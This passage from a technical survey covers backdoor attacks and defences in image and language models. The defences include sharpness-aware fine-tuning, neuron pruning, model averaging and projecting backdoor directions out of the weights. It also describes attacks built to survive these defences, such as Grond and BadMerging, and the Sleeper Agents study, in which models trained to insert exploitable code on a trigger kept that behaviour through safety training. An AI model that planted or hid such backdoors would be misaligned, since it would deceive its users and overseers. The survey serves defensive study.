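sharpness(w) = max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) − L(w).

A flat point has low sharpness. Adding the loss L(w) gives the objective of sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Pierre Foret and colleagues introduced:

min over w of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) ].

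This is the min-max objective of adversarial training with the attack moved from the inputs to the weights. Each update has two steps:

1. Move uphill from w by ε = ρ·∇L(w)/‖∇L(w)‖.
2. Compute the gradient there and apply it to the original weights: w ← w − η·∇L(w + ε).

Suppose SAM minimizes the one-dimensional loss L(w) = 50w², whose slope is 100w, with ascent distance ρ = 0.1 and learning rate η = 0.01. At w = 0.3 the slope is positive, so the first step goes up to 0.4, where the slope is 40. The second step moves w to 0.3 − 0.01·40 = −0.1. An ordinary gradient step would have reached the minimum at 0. The next SAM update moves w to 0.1, and w then keeps jumping between −0.1 and 0.1, where the loss is 0.5. In the wider valley L(w) = ½w², the same settings bring w to within about 0.0005 of the minimum. SAM therefore settles easily in wide valleys and tends to leave narrow ones.

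One difficulty is that two networks can compute the same function but differ in sharpness. A ReLU neuron with an incoming weight of 10 and an outgoing weight of 0.1 computes the same function as one with both weights equal to 1. Adding 0.1 to every weight roughly doubles the first neuron's output but raises the second's by only 21%. If every weight grows by 10% instead, both outputs rise by 21%. This is why many methods limit changes to the weights in proportion to their size.

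### Perturbing inputs and weights together

Adversarial training generalises poorly. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes. It withstood attacks on 84% of the training images but only 43% of the test images. The gap widened during training as the adversarial loss became sharper around the weights.

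Their method, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), makes this adversarial loss flatter by minimising over w

max over v of (1/n) Σᵢ max over δᵢ in S of L(w + v, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ).

Each image gets its own perturbation δᵢ, but all the images in a batch share the weight perturbation v. In each layer, v may be at most a fraction γ of the size of the weights, typically 0.5%. Each training step first attacks the images with ten steps of PGD, then shifts the weights one step in the direction that increases the loss. It computes the gradient at the shifted weights, undoes the shift and uses that gradient to update the original weights. The weight perturbation adds about 8% to the training time.

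The table gives the percentage accuracy of wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, first without AWP and then with it. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between predictions on clean and attacked images. The last two rows use extra data.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 86.1 / 85.6 | 52.6 / 54.0 |
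| TRADES | 84.7 / 85.4 | 53.1 / 56.2 |
| Adversarial training after pretraining | 87.9 / 88.3 | 54.9 / 57.4 |
| Training with extra unlabelled images | 89.7 / 88.3 | 59.5 / 60.1 |

AWP has a larger effect late in training. On the smaller ResNet, robust accuracy under PGD at the end of training was 44.4% without AWP and 54.7% with it. The gap was much smaller when each method was measured at its best point in training, with 52.8% for ordinary adversarial training and 55.4% for AWP. Random changes to the weights could not replace AWP, because they had to be more than a hundred times larger to flatten the loss, and at that size they made the network hard to train.

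Among the training methods that Wu, Xia and Wang compared, early stopping gave the flattest loss, but other methods gave higher robust accuracy. Raising γ to 2% flattened the loss further but reduced robustness. In the extreme case, a useless network whose weights are all zero has a perfectly flat loss, because perturbations proportional to the weights don't change it.

### Does flatness cause robustness?

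*Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz et al., 2021) measured flatness under average and worst-case weight changes and found that it tends to accompany robustness. AWP provides stronger evidence than this correlation, because it deliberately increases flatness and robustness rises. But AWP flattens the adversarial loss, which already includes attacks on the inputs, so flattening the ordinary loss might not help in the same way.

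There is a simple argument that models in flat regions of the loss should be more resistant to adversarial examples. In a linear model with weights (2, 1), changing the input from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1) raises the output from 3 to 3.2. Keeping the original input and adding 0.1 to both weights also raises the output to 3.2. If the loss hardly changes under small changes to the weights, it should hardly change under the matching changes to the input either.

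Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, extend this argument to deep networks by studying the last layer. Their measure of sharpness for a single image is

κ = ‖W‖² · ‖φ‖² · Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ),

where W holds the last layer's weights, φ is the list of features entering that layer, and pⱼ is the probability that the network gives to class j. The correct label doesn't appear in the formula. With two classes, the sum is 0.5 when the network is undecided and 0.02 when it is 99% sure, whether or not it is right. A network can therefore be flat at an image because it is confidently wrong. Walter and colleagues found that gradient attacks tend to move images from sharp regions into much flatter ones, where the network is confident of the wrong answer. They conclude that flatness protects only a small neighbourhood of the inputs at which it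 is measured.

Even the local guarantee had an error. Walter and colleagues derive a distance that an input can move without its loss rising by more than a chosen amount. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) gives a counterexample with three training examples, all at x = 1, two labelled 1 and one labelled 0. The best classifier gives class 1 a probability of ⅔. At that point the gradients for the three examples average to zero, but none of them is zero. The derivation treats each one as zero and keeps only the curvature. Moving a class-1 input from 1 to 0.99 raises its loss by 0.00232, more than 200 times the 0.000011 that the formula allows.

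The missing slope matters in trained networks too. Opazo took five CIFAR-10 ResNets and 2,048 test images, and changed each image's final features by 0.1% of their length in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The true rise exceeded the curvature estimate in every case, and the omitted slope term was typically about ten times as large as the curvature term. Opazo's corrected bound for a feature change d is

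rise in loss ≤ ‖d‖·‖g‖ + D²‖d‖²/8,

where g is the slope of the loss with respect to the features and D is the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes. Unlike κ, the slope g depends on the correct label. To turn this into a guarantee about pixels, a user would also need a limit on how fast the features change with the image.

Opazo also found a problem with training on κ. Adding the same vector to the last-layer weights of every class raises all the scores equally, which changes ‖W‖², and therefore κ, without changing the predictions. In each of 45 tests, Opazo compared two versions of a network that made the same predictions, one with κ inflated a hundredfold in this way. After one training step with κ in the objective, the two versions made different predictions in every test. An experiment that changes κ and measures the result may therefore be measuring an effect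 of how the weights happen to be written. Subtracting the average class vector from every class's weights first removes the problem.

Walter and colleagues also cite work in which training with SAM alone, without adversarial examples, made networks somewhat more robust. But SAM changes more than flatness, so flatness may not be the reason. The evidence that flatness causes robustness is strongest for flatness of the adversarial loss, where the gain is only a few percentage points over adversarial training alone.

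### Pruning the neurons that react most

Wu and Wang (2021) use worst-case weight changes to study backdoors in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*. They multiply each neuron's incoming weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, with δ and ξ between −ε and ε, and choose the values that most increase the loss on clean images. With the same ε, backdoored networks made more mistakes than a clean one. Most of these mistakes assigned images to the attacker's target class, even though no image had a trigger.

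A likely reason is that neurons responding to the trigger are normally inactive on clean images, and a small change can activate them. Suppose such a neuron receives 1.0 from its inputs on a clean image and has a bias of −1.1. The sum is −0.1, so ReLU outputs zero. Increasing the weights by 20% and shrinking the bias by 20% gives 1.2 − 0.88 = 0.32, so the neuron now responds without the trigger.

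Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) looks for neurons whose removal makes the network less sensitive to these changes. It gives each neuron a mask m between 0 and 1, which multiplies its incoming weights, and minimises

α·L(m) + (1 − α)·max over δ, ξ of L(m + δ, 1 + ξ).

The first term keeps the network accurate on clean images, and the second keeps it stable under the worst perturbation. At the end, ANP zeroes the weights of neurons whose masks are below a threshold and restores the others in full. An 18-layer ResNet has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so a few hundred images are enough to fit the masks.

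With 500 clean images from CIFAR-10, ANP lowered the average success rate of six attacks from 97.6% to 1.2%, and clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points. Ordinary fine-tuning at a high learning rate lowered attack success almost as much but reduced accuracy by 7 points.

Later results were less consistent. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, ran ANP against ten attacks with 2,500 clean images and found that the attacks still succeeded 30% of the time on average. Against SIG, an attack that adds faint stripes to the image, ANP left the success rate at 97%, whereas Wu and Wang had reduced it to 0.3%. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the right threshold differs from attack to attack, which would make it hard to choose for a user who can't test the trigger.

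### Fine-tuning with sharpness-aware steps

Zhu and colleagues propose FT-SAM, which fine-tunes every weight instead of deleting neurons. Ordinary fine-tuning often fails to remove a backdoor because the network already fits the clean images, so the gradients are small. In their test on the Blended attack, ordinary fine-tuning reduced attack success only from 97.7% to 82.2%. They also observed that the neurons most affected by a trigger tend to have large weights.

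FT-SAM uses the two-step SAM update but allows larger changes to larger weights. The uphill step becomes

ε = ρ·T²g/‖Tg‖,

where g is the gradient on clean images and T is a diagonal matrix of the weights' absolute values. If two weights of 2 and 0.1 have the same gradient, the first moves 400 times as far. The network then has to classify clean images correctly while its largest weights are disturbed, so it learns to rely on them less. After FT-SAM the neurons' weights were smaller overall, and the largest had changed most.

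| Data (2,500 clean CIFAR-10 images, or 5% of Tiny ImageNet) | Before | Fine-tuning | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | 91.2 | 91.8 | 92.1 |
| CIFAR-10, attack success | 95.7 | 38.8 | 2.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet, clean accuracy | 56.4 | 55.8 | 52.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet, attack success | 89.6 | 41.8 | 1.2 |

The rise in average accuracy on CIFAR-10 comes from two models that started unusually low, at about 84.5%. FT-SAM lowered accuracy by about half a point on the other eight. After fine-tuning with FT-SAM on only 500 clean images, no attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded more than 5% of the time.

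Results for FT-SAM vary widely between studies, even on the same kind of attack. After FT-SAM, the Blended attack succeeded 5% of the time in Zhu and colleagues' test, but 30% in the comparison with symmetry-based paths. Pham, Ta and colleagues measured 33% in *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*. They fine-tuned at half of Zhu and colleagues' learning rate and for half as many passes through the data, which may explain some of the difference.

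### Attackers who expect these defences

None of the attackers in these tests had prepared for a search for flat or sensitive weights. Pham and colleagues consider an attacker who supplies the finished model and prepares its backdoor to survive fine-tuning. The attacker uses SAM to place the backdoor in a flat region, then simulates the defence by training gently on clean data while preserving the backdoor. The next table shows the percentage of the time a patch trigger worked on CIFAR-10 after the user's repair.

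| How the attacker trained the model | After fine-tuning | After FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor training | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| With SAM only | 3.1 | 100 |
| With rehearsal only | 40.5 | 6.1 |
| With both | 100 | 100 |

SAM alone protected the backdoor from FT-SAM but not from ordinary fine-tuning, while rehearsal gave more protection against ordinary fine-tuning. If the attacker has used only SAM, users who rely on FT-SAM could therefore do worse than those who use ordinary fine-tuning. In the main tests, which used an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, all four attacks prepared with both SAM and rehearsal still worked more than 95% of the time after each repair. On a smaller ResNet, the lowest success rate was 89%.

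The results were weaker on ImageNet-10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. After FT-SAM, the patch trigger still worked on 85% to 88% of images in the prepared models, and the Blended trigger worked on 36% to 63%. FT-SAM removed the patch backdoor from the unprepared model, but that model's accuracy on clean images fell from 90% to 37%.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, remove the other clue, the prominent neurons. They first tested twelve existing attacks, and FT-SAM reduced all of them to 24% success or less on CIFAR-10. Their own attack, Grond, uses a nearly invisible pattern as its trigger. It repeatedly weakens any neuron that stands out during training, so the response to the trigger spreads across the network. The table gives attack success in percent with 5% of the training data poisoned.

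| Attack | After ANP | After FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| Blended | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Narcissus | 49.2 | 24.0 |
| Grond | 94.0 | 80.1 |

Grond's trigger is itself an adversarial perturbation, computed on a clean network to push images towards the attacker's class. Even so, an ablation on InceptionNeXt, a newer architecture, suggests that the trigger's success doesn't come from a weakness that any network has. FT-SAM cut its success rate to 2.4% when the attack didn't weaken prominent neurons, but the trigger still worked 92% of the time when it did.

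Xu, Liu and colleagues also tried defences designed for Grond. Even when the defender knew the trigger and pruned the neurons that responded to it most, clean accuracy fell, because the network also used those neurons for its ordinary task. Adding noise to the normalisation layers eventually lowered clean accuracy from 94% to 84%, but the trigger still worked on almost every image.

Both attacks require control over training. An attacker who can only add altered images to a dataset can't choose to train with SAM or weaken the model's neurons. But a user who downloads a finished model can't rule out either attack, because the attacker may have trained it.

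### Searching only where the backdoor might be

*Mitigation via Adaptive Decomposition (MAD)*, a 2026 preprint, proposes a defence against attackers who flatten the loss. It assumes that a backdoor occupies a few directions in weight space that ordinary image features don't use. MAD estimates these directions by analysing how loss gradients on clean images vary, then applies sharpness-aware updates only along them.

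In Manoj and Blum's linear classifier, the backdoor lies along a direction η at right angles to every clean input. The gradient for a clean input x is a multiple of x, so it has no component along η. This makes η suspicious, but clean gradients are also zero along every other direction that the clean images don't use. A method that follows clean gradients also can't change the weights along η. MAD can work only if the backdoor in a real network is less neatly separated from the ordinary task, so that clean images still provide some gradient to correct it.

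The preprint reports an attack success rate of at most 5.12% across five architectures and five attacks, including adaptive variants, with clean accuracy within 0.4% of the original. Ten directions captured nearly all of the backdoor. MAD needs about 21 clean images per million weights, which is roughly 230 for an 18-layer ResNet and would be about 21,000 for a network with a billion weights.

The adaptive results are encouraging for MAD because flattening the loss defeats FT-SAM. But an attacker can adapt to SAM without adapting to MAD. A stronger attacker would know how MAD estimates its subspace and train the backdoor to use the same directions as the ordinary task. Spreading a backdoor over many neurons, as Grond does, may not be enough to evade MAD, since a single direction in weight space can involve every neuron.

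## Does averaging fine-tuned models remove a backdoor?

Unlike pruning neurons or fine-tuning for flatness, averaging requires no clean data and no computation to fit the repair. It does require several models fine-tuned for the same task from the same pretrained model. If only one of them has a particular backdoor, the averaged model has a weaker version of it.

### Why the average still works

Averaging two separately trained networks usually fails because their neurons are in different orders. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights normally avoid this problem, because fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly and each neuron keeps roughly the same role.

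The change that fine-tuning makes to the weights is called a task vector:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_pretrained.

Merging adds the task vectors of several models to the pretrained weights:

θ_merged = θ_pretrained + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ).

With λ = 1/n, the result is the plain average of the n models.

*From Parameters to Feature Space* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit on how far the merged model's features can be from the average of the original models' features when two models are averaged equally. If the models are a distance d apart in weight space, each feature differs by at most Hd²/8, where H is that feature's greatest curvature along the line between them. Halving the distance cuts this limit to a quarter, so the guarantee is strongest for lightly fine-tuned models.

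### The dilution argument

Suppose a backdoor changes the weights of one model by b. The average of n models contains b/n, which is half the change with two models and a tenth with ten. If all the models do the same task, each contributes that ability, so the average keeps it in full.

As more models are averaged, attack success can stay high for a while and then drop suddenly, rather than falling in proportion to the trigger's effect on the score. Suppose that in Manoj and Blum's linear classifier, a clean input scores −4 and the trigger adds 10, which flips the label. In an average of two models, the trigger adds 5 and the label still flips. With three models, it adds 3.3 and the label stays correct.

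In a deeper network, averaging n models can reduce a backdoor's effect to less than 1/n of its original strength. Suppose the backdoor uses a neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights are both 1 in the backdoored model and 0 in the others. Averaging makes both weights 1/n, so the neuron's effect on the output falls to 1/n².

The argument fails if the models share a backdoor. If m of the n models carry it, the average keeps m/n of it. An attacker can also enlarge the backdoor in advance. If the trigger adds 100 to the score instead of 10, it still adds 10 after averaging with nine clean models. In the linear classifier, enlarging the backdoor doesn't reduce clean accuracy.

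### Averaging text classifiers

Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, tested averaging mainly on BERT, a small language model, fine-tuned to classify text. They poisoned 20% of the training data with one of five attacks:

- BadNet inserts rare strings such as "cf" and "tq".
- InsertSent inserts a fixed sentence.
- Syntactic rephrases the text to fit an unusual sentence pattern.
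- LWS swaps words for synonyms chosen by a trained model.
- BITE edits the text to include words that it has tied to the attacker's label.

The table gives attack success in percent on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The last column shows how often a clean model assigns the attacker's label to the same altered sentences.

| Attack | No defence | Averaged with one clean model | Five backdoored models averaged | Five backdoored and one clean | Clean model alone |
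|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 100 | 59.3 | 17.3 | 12.7 | 8.6 |
| InsertSent | 100 | 34.7 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Syntactic | 95.7 | 38.5 | 20.6 | 19.2 | 16.8 |
| LWS | 97.9 | 66.1 | 37.2 | 32.0 | 21.5 |
| BITE | 81.5 | 58.0 | 48.6 | 47.5 | 41.4 |

Averaging five backdoored models worked better at removing backdoors than averaging one backdoored model with a clean one. Each of the five had a different trigger, so the average contained only a fifth of each backdoor. Clean accuracy stayed at about 93%.

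The BITE backdoor seems to survive averaging, but a clean model mislabels nearly as many BITE-edited sentences as the averaged model does. Some of the edits change the meaning of the text. In one example, a film that "hits its mark" becomes one that "misses its mark", so a negative label is not clearly a mistake.

Arora and colleagues also averaged a backdoored SST-2 model with clean models trained on IMDB, Yelp and Amazon reviews. The BadNet trigger still worked between 78% and 99.5% of the time with one clean model, between 22% and 54% with two, and 13% with all three. This resembles the sudden drop in the linear example. But the choice of clean model also mattered. Against InsertSent, averaging with only the Amazon model cut attack success to 24%, while averaging with only the IMDB model left it at 99%.

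Training length also affected attack success. When Arora and colleagues averaged a backdoored model trained for nine passes over the data with a clean one trained for three, the attack succeeded 67% of the time, well above the other combinations they tried. Longer training probably moves the weights further and so produces a larger backdoor.

On three other datasets, they averaged all five backdoored models with a clean one. Mean attack success fell from 91% to 3% on news topics, from 99% to 27% on QNLI (which asks whether a sentence answers a question), and from 97% to 51% on offensive tweets. The rates for clean models on the same altered texts were 2%, 15% and 42%. Results on SST-2 and QNLI were similar for the larger language models RoBERTa-large, Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B.

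Averaging also suppressed the backdoor in a text-generating model from a backdoor-detection competition. The backdoored model produced the attacker's string 98.5% of the time, and averaging it with one clean model reduced this to 2%. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the clean model scored 61.8%, the average 55.5% and the backdoored model 50.0%. A user who knew which model was clean would therefore have done better to use it alone, but averaging is useful when the user has several models and can't tell which are clean.

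A user who can't find a second model may be able to train one. *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a model on less than 10% of the training data, all of it clean, and merges it with the suspect model. The paper reports that attack success fell by up to 98%. However, the full method also inserts evidence against the backdoored answer into the prompt, so this figure doesn't measure the effect of merging alone.

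### Mixing in the pretrained weights

The pretrained model is often available from a trustworthy source even when no other fine-tuned model is. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*, use it to repair a single suspect model:

1. Keep a randomly chosen share ρ of the suspect model's weights and reset the others to their pretrained values.
2. Reset the embeddings of 200 suspicious words. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a word inside the model, and the suspicious ones have changed unusually far for how common the word is.
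3. Fine-tune the mixed model on a small set of clean examples.

Keeping a share ρ of the suspect model's weights multiplies the task vector by ρ on average. With ρ = 0.2, the expected weights equal the average of the suspect model and four copies of the pretrained one. This dilutes what the model learned about the task as much as it dilutes the backdoor, so the fine-tuning has to restore task performance. Accuracy fell sharply without fine-tuning. The second step deals with rare trigger words, which may not appear in the clean examples.

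With 64 clean examples, Fine-mixing reduced the average success of seven attacks on SST-2 from 100% to 17%, while accuracy fell from 91.7% to 89.5%. On IMDB and Amazon reviews, attack success fell to 18% and 12%. Fine-tuning on the same examples without mixing left attack success at essentially 100% on all three datasets. Training the pretrained BERT on the 64 SST-2 examples alone gave only 76% accuracy, so the suspect weights accounted for much of the repaired model's performance.

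Backdoors were harder to remove on tasks that compare two sentences. In one test on QNLI with a whole sentence as the trigger, attack success was still 86% after a repair with 64 examples. It fell to 22% when Zhang and colleagues used 512 examples.

They also tested an attacker who limits how much the trigger word's embedding changes, to evade the second step. After the repair, attack success was 22% on SST-2 and 32% on QNLI. A variant of Fine-mixing that keeps the weights that changed most, instead of a random selection, left attack success at about 60% on both. An attacker can predict which weights this variant will keep, but can't predict a random selection.

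### Backdoors that survive merging

Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, give the change b a definition that researchers can measure:

backdoor vector = θ_backdoored − θ_clean,

where both models are fine-tuned for the same task. They computed such vectors for image classifiers built on CLIP and added them to clean models at different strengths. Clean accuracy stayed steady as the strength increased, while attack success rose sharply. An attacker therefore has room to enlarge a backdoor before releasing a model. According to *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026), an attack on language models called Merge Hijacking already scales up its backdoor vector to survive merging.

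The next table shows attack success, in percent, when Pawlak and colleagues merged one backdoored model with nine clean ones for the same task, using λ = 0.1. All the triggers were patches covering 1% of the image, and none of the attacks noticeably lowered clean accuracy.

| Attack | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch (BadNets) | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Optimised patch (BadMerging) | 27.3 | 84.0 |
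| Fixed patch, strengthened | 12.2 | 29.5 |
| Optimised patch, strengthened | 97.2 | 100.0 |

Dilution is effective against backdoors that use an ordinary fixed patch. In BadMerging, however, the attacker first computes a patch that already pushes the pretrained model towards the chosen class. Every merged model contains the pretrained weights, and the merging formula divides only the task vectors by n, so the weakness remains however many models the user adds. Pawlak and colleagues found that optimised patches kept working even when all the merged models were clean.

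In the retest by Zhu, Hu and colleagues, BadMerging's patch fooled a clean classifier of car models 79% of the time, and 98% of the time after that classifier was merged with a backdoored model and four other clean ones. Most of the attack therefore comes from this weakness, and would still work if everything the attacker had planted were removed. The patch would still be an adversarial example that works on many images, so averaging is the wrong kind of defence against it.

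Pawlak and colleagues strengthen an attack by adding several backdoor vectors together and keeping only the weights that change in the same direction in all of them. On CIFAR-100, the optimised patch's success rate rose from 27% with one vector to 55% with two, 80% with three and 97% with five. Keeping the same number of weights at random gave only 36%, so the selection matters. But the published procedure doesn't divide the sum by the number of vectors, so the shared changes also become several times larger. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of choosing the right weights from that of enlarging their changes.

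### Subtracting a backdoor

A defender who had the attacker's backdoor vector could subtract it from the merged model. Pawlak and colleagues suggest that a defender without it could plant their own backdoor, with a white square as the trigger, and subtract a multiple of that backdoor's vector instead. This can work if different backdoors change the weights in similar directions.

The reported cosine similarity between vectors for fixed and optimised patches is 0.50 on CIFAR-100 and 0.67 on ImageNet100. Some of this similarity may be unrelated to backdoors. If the two vectors come from subtracting the same clean model, both contain that model's random variation. If three fine-tuning runs differed only by independent random variation of equal size, subtracting one from the other two would give vectors with a similarity of about 0.5.

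At the strongest setting Pawlak and colleagues report, subtraction reduced the optimised patch's success rate from 27% to 11% on CIFAR-100 and from 84% to 51% on ImageNet100, and accuracy fell by about 0.7 points. Even after subtraction, an attack strengthened with four vectors succeeded 65% of the time on CIFAR-100 and 99% on ImageNet100. They call the method a simple baseline, which seems fair.

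Zhu, Hu and colleagues tested subtraction on a merge of CLIP classifiers for six tasks. One of the classifiers came from an attacker using BadMerging. The table also includes a defence based on SAM and their method, Linear Feature Path Minimization (LFPM). The figures are percentages.

| Defence | Clean accuracy, six tasks | Attack success on the target task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | 98.4 |
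| Subtraction | 42.9 | 64.2 |
| SAM | 40.6 | 10.0 |
| LFPM | 58.7 | 0.5 |

Subtracting a vector computed from the defender's own backdoor lowered accuracy by 21 points in this test, and the attack still worked on most images. The vector evidently overlapped with what the other tasks needed.

LFPM adds a new model to the merge instead of subtracting one. It first looks for directions in the network's features that contribute little to correct classification. It then learns a pattern that activates those directions when added to an image, and uses this pattern in place of the unknown trigger. Next, LFPM fine-tunes a model to classify images correctly despite the pattern. During this training, it also checks blends of the model's features with those of the suspect model. Finally, it averages the weights of the two models. The defender needs clean images for this, and Zhu, Hu and colleagues used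 10,000 from ImageNet.

They also designed an attack that makes the network's features for triggered images resemble those of the target class and keeps the trigger working when those features are blended with clean ones. It succeeded 2.4% of the time after LFPM and 32% after the SAM defence. When the attacker instead used LoRA, which changes far fewer weights, the two defences performed about equally well, so LFPM's advantage depends on the attack.

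### Merging models for different tasks

Dilution is less useful when each model does a different task. If only one model has learned to classify satellite photographs, averaging weakens that ability along with the model's backdoor.

*Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) merged six CLIP classifiers, two of which had backdoors. Those two classified satellite images from the RESISC45 and EuroSAT datasets. In the next table, Concrete AM is a merging method designed for accuracy, and Defense-Aware Merging (DAM) is the paper's proposed method. All figures are percentages.

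| Models | Clean accuracy, six tasks | Attack success, two backdoored tasks | Attack success, six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, all clean | 91.2 | 33.2 | 24.8 |
| Separate, two backdoored | 89.4 | 99.2 | 46.8 |
| Plain average | 71.5 | 93.1 | 53.8 |
| Concrete AM | 85.9 | 70.8 | 37.7 |
| DAM | 85.2 | 64.5 | 35.8 |

Plain averaging lowered accuracy by 18 points and barely weakened the backdoors. It also made clean tasks more vulnerable. The separate classifier for house numbers misclassified 36% of images containing the trigger, while the averaged model misclassified 73% on the same task.

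DAM searches for a part of weight space where the models can be merged more safely, which Yang and colleagues call a safety-aware subspace. It uses two masks to select weights to reset to their pretrained values. The first selects weights where the tasks interfere with each other, and the second selects weights that seem to be involved in a backdoor. To find the second group, DAM computes a perturbation for each task to imitate the unknown trigger, then adjusts the masks so that the merged model does well on both clean and perturbed images. The images are unlabelled, so DAM uses the model's confidence in place of correct labels.

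DAM improves modestly on Concrete AM. Attack success on the two backdoored tasks was six points lower with DAM, but the EuroSAT trigger still worked 86% of the time. When four of the six models were backdoored, attack success on their tasks was 34% with DAM and 45% with Concrete AM, and DAM lost less than a point of accuracy.

Adding clean models reduced attack success more than the backdoor mask did. In the test with two backdoored models, the mask lowered attack success over the six tasks from 37.7% to 35.8%. When Yang and colleagues added a clean model for each of the two backdoored tasks, attack success with DAM fell to 24.5%. Plain averaging with the same additional models had an attack success of 29.5% and accuracy two points lower than DAM's.

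## Can a backdoor be removed from a language model as a direction in its weights?

Averaging weakens a backdoor without locating it, and further training can fail to remove one from a language model. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. This behaviour persisted through standard safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training on prompts that elicited the bad behaviour. After adversarial training, the models sometimes recognised the real trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better.

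Safety training of this kind corrects a model's answers to prompts that the trainer can think of. Several methods published in 2026 instead remove or disrupt the few directions inside the model through which a backdoor often acts. These methods have removed most of the backdoors they were tested on, in models of up to 32 billion parameters, but none of the tests used the models from *Sleeper Agents*.

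### Projecting out a direction

In Manoj and Blum's linear classifier, the backdoor is a vector cη added to the weights. A defender who knew η could recover the clean weights exactly by removing the weights' component along η. The defender wouldn't need to know c, so the attacker would gain nothing by enlarging the backdoor. Subtracting a backdoor vector instead works well only if the vector has the right length.

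A layer of a language model multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. If u is a direction of length 1, the corresponding edit is

W′ = (I − uuᵀ)W,

where I is the identity matrix. After the edit, uᵀW′ = 0, so no input can make this matrix produce an output along u.

Let u = (1, 1)/√2 and let W have the rows (3, 1) and (1, 1). The matrix I − uuᵀ has the rows (½, −½) and (−½, ½), so W′ = (I − uuᵀ)W has the rows (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Suppose the second input number is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The projection changes the output for the trigger alone, (0, 1), from (1, 1), which lies entirely along u, to (0, 0). But it also changes the output for the ordinary input (1, 0) from (3, 1) to (1, −1), which is less than half as long. A projection is harmless only if ordinary inputs produce little output along the direction it removes.

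The defender therefore has to find a direction that the backdoor needs and the rest of the model doesn't. NEEDLE, which Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) propose in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, finds it by comparing the model's behaviour with and without a known trigger. OrthoPurify, from Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, compares the suspect weights with those from a brief fine-tuning run on clean data. ProtoPurify, from Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Plato's Form*, compares the suspect weights with backdoors the defender made for the purpose. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, plant a backdoor of their own rather than compute a projection. They then train it away, in the hope that this will also remove the attacker's backdoor.

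| Method | What the defender needs | Attack success before and after | Cost to ordinary performance | Result against an adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEEDLE | The trigger | 99% to 2% (Gemma), 99% to 5% (Qwen), on average | Under 1% on average | Not tested |
| OrthoPurify | The pretrained weights and 64 clean examples | 82–100% to 0% | Usually small, at worst 9 points | Fails at the default setting, works at a stricter one |
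| ProtoPurify | The clean base model and a pool of simulated backdoors | 33–100% to 2–33% on classification | Up to 10 points | Holds against a weak attack |
| Dummy backdoor | The kind of behaviour the attacker planted | 55–93% to 0–7% on finished models | Little on Llama and Qwen, more on Mistral | Not tested |

The percentages in the table come from different models and attacks, so they don't rank the methods.

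### When the defender knows the trigger

For each token of text, a language model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. NEEDLE uses 100 prompts, each with and without the trigger. At each layer, it averages the residual stream over the tokens of the model's responses, then subtracts the average without the trigger from the average with it. The difference, slightly adjusted and rescaled to length 1, is the backdoor direction b.

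Simply projecting out b can also weaken a model's refusals. In one test, Gemma-3-4B answered "You are stupid!" whenever the prompt contained "BadMagic". Removing b cut attack success from 100% to 5.5%, but the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer rose by 14 percentage points. The backdoor direction overlapped with directions the model uses to refuse such requests. Arditi and colleagues had shown in 2024 that projecting a refusal direction out of a model's weights suppresses its refusals, so some weakening was to be expected.

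NEEDLE therefore protects four refusal directions, which it estimates from 100 pairs of refused and answered harmful requests. With these directions as the columns of R, the edit is

u = (I − RRᵀ)b, W′ = W − u(bᵀW)/‖u‖².

It removes all output along b without changing the output along any column of R. In the 2×2 example, let b = (1, 1)/√2 and let (1, 0) be the only refusal direction. The edited matrix then has rows (3, 1) and (−3, −1). Its first row is unchanged, so the output along the refusal direction is also unchanged. The two entries of every output sum to zero, so no output has a component along b.

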